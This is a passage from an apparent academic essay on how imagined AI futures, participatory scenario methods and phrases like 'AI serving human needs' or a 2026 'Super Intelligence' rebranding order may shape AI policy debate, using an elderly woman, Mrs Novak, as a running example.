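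One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found no drop. The simplest form of the distraction argument, that people have a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up, therefore looks wrong.

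But the participants in these experiments read a few headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards. They could also rate both kinds of harm as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Researchers could check this by counting hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

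Campaigners who want the public to act have a different complaint, that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say they think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the threat to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people to confirm that harms closer to everyday life, such as losing a job or damage to mental health, arouse more concern. Extinction stories may therefore influence the general public less than either their critics or their promoters suppose, though they could still influence a few officials.

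### The view that visions come afterwards

Sceptics would say that money, rivalry and technical results determine AI policy, and that politicians choose a vision afterwards to justify it. On this view, the four governments told the same story because they had seen the same technical advances and were competing with one another, and each then backed the kind of AI that suited its industries or its rulers. RAISE serves an EU that wants to depend less on foreign technology. Vance opposed heavy regulation before *AI 2027* existed, and still put competition with China first after reading it. An observer who knew only these interests could have predicted most of what happened.

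The best reply to sceptics who explain policy by rivalry is that interests depend on what people expect. Racing China is in America's interest if AI is like earlier technologies and the winner stays in control of it. If races to superintelligence end in disaster, as in the first ending of *AI 2027*, both countries would gain by slowing down. A government cannot work out which of these situations it is in from figures for investment or market share. Even Vance's hard-headed argument against a pause relied on an imagined future in which Chinese AI enslaves Americans. So sceptics who explain policy by rivalry have already assumed something about what the winner will get.

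A government's interests may explain why it prefers one option to another, and its expectations help determine what it believes those interests are. But researchers can find an expectation behind every decision, so they need evidence from particular cases to decide between the two explanations.

Archives could supply some of that evidence. If a draft from the Commission's research department proposed an institute like RAISE before October 2023, the workshop didn't originate the idea. If the proposal first appears in notes by officials who attended, the workshop deserves more credit. For *AI 2027*, the best evidence would be the vice-president's briefing papers from before and after April 2025, which would show whether his staff began to treat a pause as a real option. For national strategies, researchers would need to know whether finance ministries fixed the sums before anybody drafted the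 vision. Jasanoff and Kim could use declassified papers on nuclear power because decades had passed. The public can already request documents from the Commission, so RAISE may be the first of the three cases that anyone can settle.

Comparing countries is a relatively quick way to test whether imagined futures affect AI policy. Governments everywhere encountered ChatGPT at about the same time, in late 2022, after all the documents in Bareis and Katzenbach's study had been published. If technical results and economic interests drive policy, countries with similar industries should have reacted similarly, whatever their earlier strategies had promised, but if visions matter, their reactions should have differed in ways that match those strategies. The most useful cases are countries whose visions conflict with their interests. France's strategy promised humanist AI but also aimed to exploit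 the economy's existing strengths, so its position on any rule that protects citizens at the expense of a French company would show which goal it put first.

Elections offer another comparison because they can quickly replace a government's vision while the country's industries and foreign rivals stay the same. Bareis and Katzenbach report that the American approach to AI changed substantially when Trump took office in 2017, which is hard to explain by national interests alone. But a new president also brings new donors and allies with their own interests. Bareis and Katzenbach also found that Biden continued much of Trump's nationalist story, which either a lasting national interest or a lasting imaginary would explain.

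An experiment could more cleanly separate the influence of scenarios from that of political pressures. Researchers could recruit several hundred legislative aides who work on technology and randomly assign half to read a detailed scenario and half to read a factual briefing of the same length on the same risks. Over the next year, they would compare the questions, hearings and amendments from the two groups' offices. Random assignment should mean that, on average, both groups had the same donors, voters and foreign rivals to worry about. If their offices behaved in the same way, sceptics would have a strong case that scenarios don't change decisions, at least when officials read them only once.

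## Who does the imagining, and which futures are hard to imagine

The four experts on Mrs Novak's panel included no carer and no old person who lived alone. If their stories influence the ministry even a little, it matters which futures they could imagine. People may fill scenarios with ideas they already had, including ones from films, although practitioners say that scenarios stretch the imagination.

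### Bad futures in detail, good ones in outline

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They wanted people without expert knowledge, so they left out students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in IT. Half the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and half between October 2024 and February 2025.

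The students imagined a very good and a very bad long-term future with AI and robots, without considering how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected. So if a student described a war against robots, Vicsek and Pinter could tell whether he expected one or just found it easy to picture.

The students easily imagined bad futures. One described a world in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, and a robot dictatorship. Another said, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a film as shorthand in this way.

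The students' good futures were mostly brief and general. One student said that health care and education would be much better and every country would be safer. Others imagined robots that cook and clean, or a house that obeys spoken commands. Ease was by far the most common theme. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect that some who said the good future was easier were being hopeful. They call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

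Although the students described disasters in detail, most thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and they typically put anything so extreme 100 to 200 years away. They thought a moderately good future, with robots helping around the house, was more achievable. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that the students lacked "narrative templates" for good futures, meaning ready-made plots with familiar characters and turning points. Science fiction has many such plots about disasters but few about a good society. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of them had mentioned it.

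This explanation is plausible, but the interviews can't rule out a simpler one. Some of the students pointed out that stories need conflict, so a good future may be hard to describe even if there are plenty of optimistic films. Researchers could check by asking students to describe good and bad futures for something films rarely cover, such as pensions. If the good futures were as vague as those for AI, a shortage of optimistic films about AI would not be the main reason for the vagueness.

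The sample is small and unrepresentative, as Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge, and young people have probably seen more dystopias than older people have. The two waves also involved different students, which makes changes over time harder to interpret. Still, students in the first wave often assumed that AI would not be truly creative for the foreseeable future, if ever, and that assumption had largely disappeared by the second wave. The later students also relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. Many still found the future hard to imagine, and the good futures they described tended to resemble the present with better gadgets.

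The bad futures were more detailed than the good ones but no more original, since much of the detail came from Hollywood films. A scenario about a robot uprising does little to help a ministry that is worried about insurers. Vicsek and Pinter are concerned that people who can picture only catastrophe and convenience will discuss what to prevent without ever discussing what to build.

They recommend backcasting because it makes participants describe a desirable future first. But the students were also asked to describe one, and most struggled, so asking is clearly not enough. The evidence for backcasting comes from a study Vicsek co-wrote, in which AI experts imagined an "entangled AI" connected with well-being, nature and justice. The experts differed from the students in both their expertise and the help they received, so either could explain their richer visions. The utopian group in Berlin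 suggests that being with others and getting an hour of encouragement may help.

### What AI practitioners didn't imagine

We might expect people who build AI to imagine its future better than students do. For *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, Hautala and Heino (2023) interviewed 35 people who worked on AI and robots, asking them about the best, worst and most likely futures. The interviews took place between autumn 2018 and summer 2019.

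Some of the practitioners' answers were similar to those given in Budapest. Practitioners, too, described a "Matrix-like" world. In their good futures, AI did the boring work while people spent time with their families, and a fridge told the grocery store what to stock. Other answers were more specific. One practitioner imagined companies holding automation at a "sweet spot", where enough people still had jobs to keep buying things. That scenario is a much better starting point for discussing policy than a robot war.

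The practitioners who described the most extreme disasters mostly expected the future to turn out well, while those who worried about the power of large corporations tended to expect the worst. As in Budapest, the most dramatic future was not the one people expected.

Hardly anyone foresaw how fast AI would progress. The practitioners generally believed that AGI would arrive, but their guesses about when ranged from 15 to 300 years away. Even the shortest guess puts AGI in 2033 or 2034, years later than the AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best AI researchers. Hautala and Heino, writing after the release of ChatGPT, also observed that the practitioners had not anticipated how quickly such tools would spread into everyday life.

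The study offers two explanations for why the practitioners underestimated AI progress. They worked far from the leading companies and couldn't see how advanced some systems already were. They also judged progress by comparing AI with humans, although machines learn differently. The study didn't test the first explanation by comparing the practitioners with people inside the leading companies, who may have been just as surprised. Whatever the cause, an expert's sense of what is plausible can be badly out of date, as it was for the group in Brussels that thought AI unlikely to produce new theorems by 2035.

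### Who writes the story and who comments on it

Many computing researchers bring in people from outside their field. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 papers and identified five main purposes for using scenarios. The most common, in 22 papers, was to gather people's needs and values. One of these studies asked older adults how a voice assistant should behave when it gives them health information. Another 12 papers aimed to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures. Ten aimed to provoke ethical reflection, ten to anticipate threats, and five to explore how people perceive new technologies.

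The reviewers also sorted the papers by how much power participants had, using four levels that Delgado and colleagues proposed. Three papers involved no participants.

| Level | What participants do | Papers | Who wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank or comment on what the researchers offer | 21 | Experts in 19, a mixed group in 2 |
| Include | Alter what the researchers have created | 13 | Experts in 3, non-experts in 2, a mixed group in 6, language models in 2 |
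| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, but with less authority than the researchers | 17 | Experts in 5, non-experts in 5, a mixed group in 7 |
| Own | Design everything as at least equal partners, and have authority over the outcome | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |

If the panel consulted Mrs Novak, she could say which of its four worlds she disliked least. But she and her neighbours might decide, if they controlled the process, that their main problem was the three flights of stairs between her flat and the card game. They might then write a story about a lift, which an expert on AI companions is unlikely to do.

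In one of the five projects at the highest level, members of two indigenous communities in Namibia and Angola walked through their surroundings together and discussed which technologies might help them. Another project, with working-class residents of Detroit, aimed to let communities express their own imaginaries instead of those shaped by institutions and markets. These visions didn't come from institutions, but they are not yet imaginaries by Jasanoff's definition, because no institution has committed itself to them.

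Non-experts wrote or evaluated scenarios in 64 percent of the papers Barnett and colleagues reviewed. Participation is therefore common, but the review doesn't show that it widens the range of futures, because Barnett and colleagues didn't compare participants' stories with what the researchers would have written alone. They suggest that projects meant to empower people tended to involve deeper participation, but they found no clear pattern when they compared projects' purposes with their levels of participation.

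### Citizens discuss chatbots

Deliberative polling can show whether discussion changes what people want from the future. Organisers survey a sample of the public, bring the participants together to discuss the subject, and survey them again. In *Navigating the Future of AI*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab describes a poll it ran with Meta in 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should develop.

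In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries of AI and Its Associated Factors*, Fan, Lee and Siu analysed how the participants' visions changed. After deliberating, participants leaned towards a future with user consent and privacy protection, and away from one with human rights violations and AI that replaces human contact. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives also rose, from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 percent in Spain.

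These people could describe a desirable future more precisely than "everything will be easier", perhaps because they had specific proposals to discuss. But they were choosing among proposals rather than inventing a future, and a company that makes chatbots had helped to set the subject. According to *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the question in an October 2024 follow-up was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". Someone who would rather have an agent that waits until she speaks to it has to reject the premise that agents should be proactive. Mrs Novak's panel had the same problem when the ministry asked what to do about companions.

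### Letting a model do the imagining

If people keep imagining the same futures, AI might suggest others. Language models can write many scenarios with little effort, and can rewrite one with a single condition changed. Two papers in the review used model-written scenarios. In one of them, Barnett and colleagues changed a scenario in this way to explore the effects of a policy under the EU's AI Act.

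In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tried the method with ten managers planning the future of recycling in the Swedish city of Borås. Two groups each chose how seven themes, such as energy prices and product design, would develop. A facilitator turned the choices into prompts, and an early version of ChatGPT drafted the stories while the managers listened to a presentation. The drafts mostly repeated the chosen trends in full sentences. But they led to one useful argument, because ChatGPT had presented some trends as good that several managers considered bad.

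The six managers who answered a survey afterwards tended to agree that helping to create a scenario made them feel it was theirs, and that ChatGPT had added value. Half thought their own group's scenario captured the future best, which Persson and colleagues take as a sign that creating a scenario doesn't bias people towards it. But with four scenarios to choose from, about a quarter would have picked their own by chance, and six answers are too few to show a bias or rule one out.

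Fröhling and colleagues tested more thoroughly how wide a range of consequences a model could generate, using AI agents to trace the effects of four products. In an early trial, more than 90 percent of the final consequences were harms, so the model also seemed to have an imagination gap. The researchers then gave each of six agents a different attitude, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", which produced more benefits. The complete process yielded 27 to 47 distinct risks per product, compared with 7 to 17 from human experts working without AI and 14 to 20 from laypeople.

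Seven specialists reviewed the risks the agents had listed for three of the products. They found the lists comprehensive, and several were glad not to start from a blank page, but they still added 19 risks. One concerned what would happen if a child told an AI toy that someone was hurting her, and whether the school or the police would find out. Another was electronic waste from discarded toys; the agents had listed no environmental risks. The agents also wrote in the language of management, with phrases such as "regulatory fragmentation".

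Rerunning the agents turned up few new risks after about 20 runs. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is now well behind the best. In a trial, GPT-5 produced about 50 percent more consequences, but like the smaller model it mentioned almost no environmental effects. The human participants worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would outdo a group of people building on one another's ideas.

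Both research teams worry that models, having learned from existing text, will repeat familiar stories. People also imagine futures from what they have read and seen, so the strongest form of this argument, that a model can only rearrange the past, is less convincing than the worry that scenarios will become uniform. Four experts who have watched the same films will still disagree about Mrs Novak, but if a hundred ministries ask the same model for scenarios, they may all receive much the same four.

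In Brussels, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab tried using AI to play citizens of the future. Its *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a workshop where participants opened four backpacks that young Europeans from 2040 had supposedly left behind. The contents included a cross-species communicator and a "sensory limitation visor". The participants guessed who the owners were, then talked to them through devices running AI characters called Zane, Rowan, Nova and Cypher.

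The silent objects led to the richest conversations. The AI characters were engaging, but their answers sometimes seemed too specific and left less room for other interpretations. Parts of the exchange also felt like an interrogation. This is the organisers' impression of a single session, though it matches the experience in Uppsala, where personal objects were enough to start a good discussion. Participants also complained that it was hard to design policies for people whose values they didn't know. An AI character can't solve that problem, because its designers had to guess those values too.

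### Experts only, or those affected too?

Experts are easier to assemble than a cross-section of the public, need less explanation before they start, and are less likely to spend a day on something that can't happen. Persson and colleagues note a concern from earlier research that participants with incomplete knowledge may create unrealistic futures. The Budapest interviews give another reason for caution, since members of the public who are asked to imagine a future without any starting material may describe something like *The Terminator*.

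But experts can filter out implausible futures only if they know what is plausible. The practitioners in Finland and Singapore might well have rejected an accurate description of 2023. Experts also didn't consistently do better than laypeople in Fröhling and colleagues' experiment. For a "griefbot", which imitates a dead relative, raters judged 43 percent of the laypeople's risks to be systemic, meaning they could affect society widely, compared with 12 percent of the experts'. For the app that arranges assisted dying, they judged all of the experts' risks to be systemic. These percentages are based on few risks, but they don't support leaving laypeople out.

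Those affected also know things that experts would have to guess, such as what a carer notices in the first minute of a visit or why Mrs Novak stopped playing cards. Pop Stefanija and Heyman are exploring citizen juries as a way to bring such knowledge into the ethics of AI. There is also a moral argument for including Mrs Novak, whether or not it improves the scenarios. She will have to live with the device, so she should have a say in whether it comes into her home. But including a few people like her doesn't make the result representative. Vicsek and Pinter warn that visions supposedly good for all humanity can reflect the interests of wealthy people in rich countries.

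The case for including those affected is stronger, provided that they get help and that experts still check the result. If the experts write first, everyone else will probably comment on the subject the experts chose. Instead, a group of old people and carers could begin by describing an ordinary day they would like to have in 2040, with recordings or pictures for anyone who finds reading difficult. The panel could then use a model to look for consequences the group had missed. Last, the engineer would mark anything she considered impossible by 2040 and give her reasons, but she couldn't delete it.

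## Does the phrase "AI serving human needs" open or close the debate?

The old people and carers describing their ideal day in 2040 would still be answering a question somebody else had worded. Most of them would probably write about machines if the ministry asked how AI could serve their needs, but more of them might mention the stairs if it asked what would make living alone easier. Hardly anyone would argue for the opposite of "AI serving human needs." Critics of the phrase think people stop asking questions once they have agreed to it, while its defenders think an agreeable phrase is a good way to get opponents talking.

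### Where the phrase comes from

The idea is older than the current enthusiasm for AI. The US National Research Council once described the goal of technology as modifying the world to meet human needs. Watkins and Human cite Kai-Fu Lee and Ben Shneiderman, who applied the phrase to AI in quite different ways.

While discussing *AI 2041*, the book he wrote with the novelist Chen Qiufan, Lee predicted that AI would learn to serve human needs. Readers of the book met this hopeful view through ten scenarios, each a short story followed by Lee's commentary.

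In a 2020 article, Shneiderman contrasted two grand goals of AI research, imitating humans and building useful applications, and preferred the second as a goal for designers. He was arguing against people who wanted machines to think and act like us, so the phrase opened a debate by offering an alternative to an aim that many AI researchers had long taken for granted.

Most recent variants of the phrase have no such opponent. In February 2025, dozens of countries at a summit in Paris signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI "for people and the planet". That November, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would always work in the service of people. India's summit in February 2026 had a Sanskrit motto meaning welfare and happiness for all.

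*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, is more specific than the Paris statement. It holds that AI should complement human intelligence rather than replace it, and warns that replacing the relationship between patients and the people who care for them would worsen the loneliness of illness. A company that makes AI companions could quote the Paris statement in its marketing without changing its product, but would find it harder to do the same with the Vatican's note.

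### What the phrase takes for granted

Anyone who asks how AI can serve human needs has made several assumptions, perhaps without believing any of them.

One assumption in the phrase is that AI is a servant, but ordinary people don't always think of it that way. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) collected more than 12,000 responses over a year from a nationally representative American sample, asking people for their metaphors for AI. The 20 dominant metaphors included, as the title indicates, thieves as well as tools. During that year, people also came to see AI as 34 percent more humanlike and 41 percent warmer on the study's measures. Some developers doubt that AI will remain a servant. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence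 a thousand times smarter than people. A servant may also have a different employer from the one we expect, as in two of Mrs Novak's worlds, where the companion worked for the insurer.

The phrase also suggests that needs exist before the technology that meets them, but a companion that keeps track of Mrs Novak's pills can create the need it meets.

The word "human" leaves out other living things. Watkins and Human count their needs too, and put "human" in square brackets in their title. The word also makes it sound as if all people need the same things. Mrs Novak needs somebody to notice when she falls, her daughter needs to sleep without checking her phone, and the carer needs enough paid hours to live on. An AI companion could help Mrs Novak and her daughter but harm the carer.

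Finally, the phrase makes AI the grammatical subject. If a ministry asks how AI can serve old people, it can receive good and bad designs for a device, but the answer "build a lift" seems off-topic.

### The critics' case

Much of the phrase's persuasive power comes from the word "need". Watkins and Human give the example of someone saying "I need coffee", which makes coffee seem "absolutely necessary and without alternative", although tea might do. Politicians and advertisers use the word in the same way. "Cryptocurrency companies need national regulations" leaves out international rules, self-regulation and better education for users. Watkins and Human also worry about AI systems that decide what people need. A system that determines what a patient needs has far more power over her than one that offers several treatments and lets her choose.

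Watkins and Human invite readers to go a day without using the word "need", which would show how often people rely on it but not that it persuades anyone. They say that statements about needs typically get people to behave as the speaker wants, but they cite no experiment.

The philosopher Nancy Fraser examined who gets to say what people need. In *Unruly Practices* (1989), she distinguished three struggles, over whether a need is a public matter, how to interpret it, and whether anyone will meet it. Debates about welfare usually concentrate on the third. But interpretation is also contested. People readily agree that the homeless need shelter, but disagree about what kind, where and on whose terms.

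Fraser's best example is the American shelters for women whose husbands beat them. Feminist activists had turned what most people treated as a private matter into a political one. In the early shelters, women who had come for help often became counsellors and organisers. When city governments began funding the shelters, they brought in professional social workers, who treated the women as clients with psychological problems. The women still got beds, but the argument about men's power over women largely disappeared from the shelters' work.

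Something similar could happen to Mrs Novak. Whether society should leave old people alone for days is a political question. Once a ministry says she needs companionship, it can give the problem to an engineer, who will reasonably ask how many hours of conversation the device should provide. Fraser still wanted people to talk about needs, but she wanted those concerned to take part in interpreting them, and thought the strongest claims should become legal rights.

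Ivan Illich, a priest turned social critic, was more hostile. In essays from the 1970s, including those in *Toward a History of Needs* (1978), he argued that doctors, teachers and other professionals had gained the authority to tell people what they lacked, and then supplied it. He thought people who had once looked after themselves and one another had learned to see themselves as clients. He also described a "radical monopoly", in which a type of product becomes hard to live without because its use has removed the alternatives. Cars do this when planners spread a city out so far that people can't walk to work.

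This is the strongest objection to the idea that needs come before technology. If every pharmacy, bank and neighbour came to assume that Mrs Novak had a companion, she really would need one, and its maker could truthfully claim to serve her. But Illich's argument doesn't hold for everything professionals offer. Diabetics needed insulin before any doctor could prescribe it, and an 83-year-old who can't get up from the kitchen floor needs help whether or not a profession provides it.

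Andy Stirling, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in a 2008 article that an assessment "closes down" a debate when it gives decision-makers a single recommendation and hides the assumptions behind it. It "opens up" the debate when it shows which options look best under which assumptions. He denied that inviting the public guarantees openness, since organisers can close down a citizens' panel by how they frame its question, just as experts can close down a cost-benefit analysis. On his view, "How can AI serve human needs?" does little harm as one question among several, but more if it is the only question a panel considers.

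### The case for a vague phrase

In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg made the classic defence of vagueness, arguing that organisations often do better with ambiguous goals because members can agree on a general aim while each interprets it differently. He called this "unified diversity". A university, for example, can commit to excellence and start hiring without first defining the term precisely. A vague slogan resembles the boundary objects that Star and Griesemer found in the Berkeley museum.

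By this argument, the vagueness of "AI serving human needs" is useful. A manufacturer, a nurses' union and a bishop could all accept an invitation to discuss it, but they would probably not all attend a meeting on whether anyone should sell AI companions to people with dementia.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, even though its wording was about as agreeable as diplomats could make it. Britain stayed out partly because of the vagueness; its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Dozens of other countries, including China, did sign, and the phrase may have helped persuade them. They might also have signed a more precise text, but nobody offered them one.

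Eisenberg's admirers less often mention his point that ambiguity also helps people in power keep their position, because they can later deny having meant anything inconvenient. If the manufacturer's companion makes old people lonelier, the manufacturer can reply that it was serving their need for safety.

The second defence is that critics can use a public promise against those who made it. Watkins and Human did this with the goal that Lee and Shneiderman had announced. They would have found it harder to make demands of developers if AI's advocates had promised only profitable software.

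OpenAI's critics have had more practical success with a similar phrase. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". When OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control over the business, former employees and others quoted those words in a public letter in April 2025 to argue that the plan betrayed the organisation's purpose. The following month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, though other pressures may also have influenced the decision. The critics could appeal to officials who supervise charities because the mission was a charity's legal purpose, whereas critics who quote a website slogan that nobody supervises can only embarrass the company.

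Both sides could therefore be right about different stages of the debate. A vague phrase may help bring people into it. After that, the phrase will help the critics only if someone has the job of asking what it means and the power to act on the answer.

### A substitution test

A panel can look for what a phrase leaves out by changing one part at a time and noting which new questions come up. The results for Mrs Novak's panel might look like this:

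| New wording | A question it brings back |
|---|---|
| AI serving human *wants* | Should the companion keep chatting because she asks it to, even if she hasn't left the flat all week? |
| AI serving human *rights* | Can she refuse it, and who must answer to her if it lets her down? |
| AI serving human *capabilities* | What could she still do by herself if it broke? |
| AI serving the needs of *all living things* | What do its power supply and the mining for its chips do to animals and plants? |
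| Meeting human needs *with or without AI* | Would a lift, a neighbour or a daily visit do more for her? |

The phrase "AI serving human needs" gets much of its appeal from the word "needs." Few companies would advertise their products as "AI serving human wants," though that would describe many of those products more accurately.

A violated right means that somebody has failed in a duty, whereas a need can go unmet without anybody having done wrong. Thinking in terms of capabilities draws attention to what people can still do when the power goes out, so the engineer might test the companion by switching it off for a week and seeing whether Mrs Novak can still phone her neighbour.

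Replacing "human" with "all living things" makes the question far too broad for a panel on home care, where a long discussion of lithium mines would be a distraction. But the wider wording suits a government deciding how many data centres to approve. The substitution shows that somebody chose the narrower question, but not that the broader one is right.

The last change, adding "with or without AI", is easy to make and matters most for Mrs Novak's panel. All the others still assume that AI will be used, so a panel could work through them carefully and never mention the lift.

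The test's substitutions do not address Fraser's main question, however, which is who defines the needs. To address it, the panel has to add that party to the phrase, as in "AI serving human needs *as the insurer defines them*" or "*as Mrs Novak defines them*".

The test also has a more basic limitation, which is that every phrase leaves something out. "AI serving human rights" would do no better. Nor does an omission prove that anyone overlooked the missing point. To learn that, we have to look at what people did with a question after they received it.

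### A workshop asked about "uptake"

The wording given to the experts who met in Brussels in October 2023 assumed that the uptake of AI in science would happen and should happen soon. The European Commission had requested advice on the "successful and timely uptake" of AI in science. The workshop's main question asked what "impetus" AI could give to scientific productivity, and what benefits, incentives and challenges AI-enabled research would bring. The word "challenges" left some room for criticism. Elsewhere SAPEA describes the request as being about how to "accelerate a responsible uptake".

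The participants thought that some people would be unable or unwilling to use AI, and proposed giving them AI-free activities, AI-free spaces and alternatives such as word processors with no AI in the background. They also noticed that AI can still affect a place where it isn't used, for example when a social media algorithm sends crowds of tourists there. They therefore distinguished places free of direct AI use from those also free of its indirect influence.

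Some of their other suggestions went against the spirit of the question. They wanted rules on which uses of AI in science are permissible, similar to rules against doping in sport. They wanted to stop employers from using AI to impose inhumane standards of productivity, for instance by tracking workers' eyes. They also doubted that AI would free people from labour, since the washing machine was supposed to do that and people filled the time with other chores.

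The question didn't stop 27 experts from having these ideas, but an official who read only the conclusion would miss them. The AI-free spaces appear in a short passage near the end of the discussion and again in a list of options for governments. The conclusion, headed "how can AI boost scientific productivity?", lists several disadvantages of AI, including outputs that nobody can explain and the loss of lucky accidents in research, but it mentions neither AI-free spaces nor the doping rules.

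This looks like closing down in Stirling's sense, and it seems to have happened when people wrote up the discussion rather than during it. SAPEA did nothing improper, because a conclusion ought to answer the client's question, but that is also why the client's wording matters so much. We can't tell how much difference the wording made, because no second group of experts received a more neutral question. The proposal was also modest. It would accommodate people who don't want AI while everyone else adopts it, but it doesn't ask whether a particular science would be better off without AI.

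### Calling everything "Super Intelligence"

The Brussels question could influence only one workshop, but the US government has since tried to rename the whole technology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the order's reasoning that government terminology should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities" and the "limitless opportunities" it creates. The order also states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the policy applies.

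The choice of name was itself a closed question. Trump had announced his preference at the United Nations the week before. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), he then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. Keeping the existing name was not an option, and the order cites no other consultation.

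The law hasn't changed. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a law firm's summary from October 2026, explains that SI covers whatever the existing statute calls AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. A program that sorts claims for home care would count. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress, so the new name could eventually change what the law covers.

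Giella notes that "superintelligence" normally refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Whether anyone should build one is among the most serious questions in AI policy, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban it. If officials use the same name for a claims-sorting program, they make his proposal harder to discuss, because a ban on superintelligence begins to sound like a ban on ordinary software. They also need another term for what worries him. This seems the most plausible way the new name might close down debate, since it removes a distinction that people were using.

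In the first ten weeks, though, it showed little sign of having worked. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use SI only for frontier models at or near the level the word implies. The State Department's page on an AI supply-chain agreement used both names. Six of the 12 project descriptions in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" still used "AI".

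Some people complied at once. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Hendrix reports that when a journalist asked whether AI had caused a failure that grounded flights across the country, the homeland security secretary corrected the journalist, then said he couldn't rule anything out. The president's own remarks suggest that a flattering name doesn't stop people from discussing danger. In early December he called the technology "super" and added that it might sometimes be "too super", so "we have to be a little bit careful".

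The lasting effects may be more mundane. Wiley Rein warns that federal terminology could diverge from the terms in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. A company would then have to work out whether a federal rule on SI and a state rule on AI cover the same product.

### Does wording change opinions?

The best recent experiment on wording suggests that wording's immediate effects can be small. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI as if it were human changes people's views of it. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and wrote two versions of each. For example, one version stated that nobody understood how the models "think", and the other that nobody understood the mechanisms behind them. Participants in the United States answered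 questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages.

When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, they found evidence that the humanlike wording had no meaningful effect on 12 of their 13 measures. The result for the other was inconclusive. The measures included who is responsible for harm, whether humans will lose control, and whether AI will replace workers.

After reading articles about AI's dangers, a separate group of 97 people had a noticeably worse opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions of AI's effect on society had shifted than if they hadn't. The evidence on safety testing is weaker, partly because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading. So people's views could change in a single session, and a text's content apparently mattered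 more than its style. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which humanlike or trust-related wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products.

This modestly supports the view that concern about slogans is exaggerated, but the evidence comes from one reading of a few pages. Officials and voters may hear a slogan hundreds of times, and Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have a larger effect. A name may also affect people differently from a style of description. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI! (2021)* points out that researchers had described automated decision systems to their participants as computer programs, well-trained algorithms and computers capable of artificial intelligence, and proposes that such differences affect how people perceive and evaluate the systems.

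There is a bigger gap between these experiments and the critics' claim. Hou and colleagues asked people for their opinions on questions the researchers had chosen, but closing down is about the questions that nobody raises. A panel member could read a brochure on AI serving human needs, keep exactly the same opinion of AI, and still not think of the lift.

To test for this, researchers could give panels the same facts and randomly assign them one of two questions. Half would discuss "How can AI serve the needs of old people who live alone?" and half "What do old people who live alone need, and how should they get it?" The researchers would record how many proposals did not involve AI, whose interests the panel considered, and whether anyone asked who should define the needs. They would check both the discussion and the written recommendations, because the Brussels workshop suggests that options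 can disappear in between. If both sets of panels raised and kept about the same range of options, the critics would be wrong about this phrase, at least for groups like these.

The defenders' claim is about who turns up, so testing it needs a different experiment. Organisers could invite several hundred developers, carers and campaigners to the same event, sending the vague title to a randomly chosen half and a blunt one to the rest. If the vague title attracted more people who disagree with each other, Eisenberg's argument would gain some support. The organisers could reveal the blunt question on arrival.

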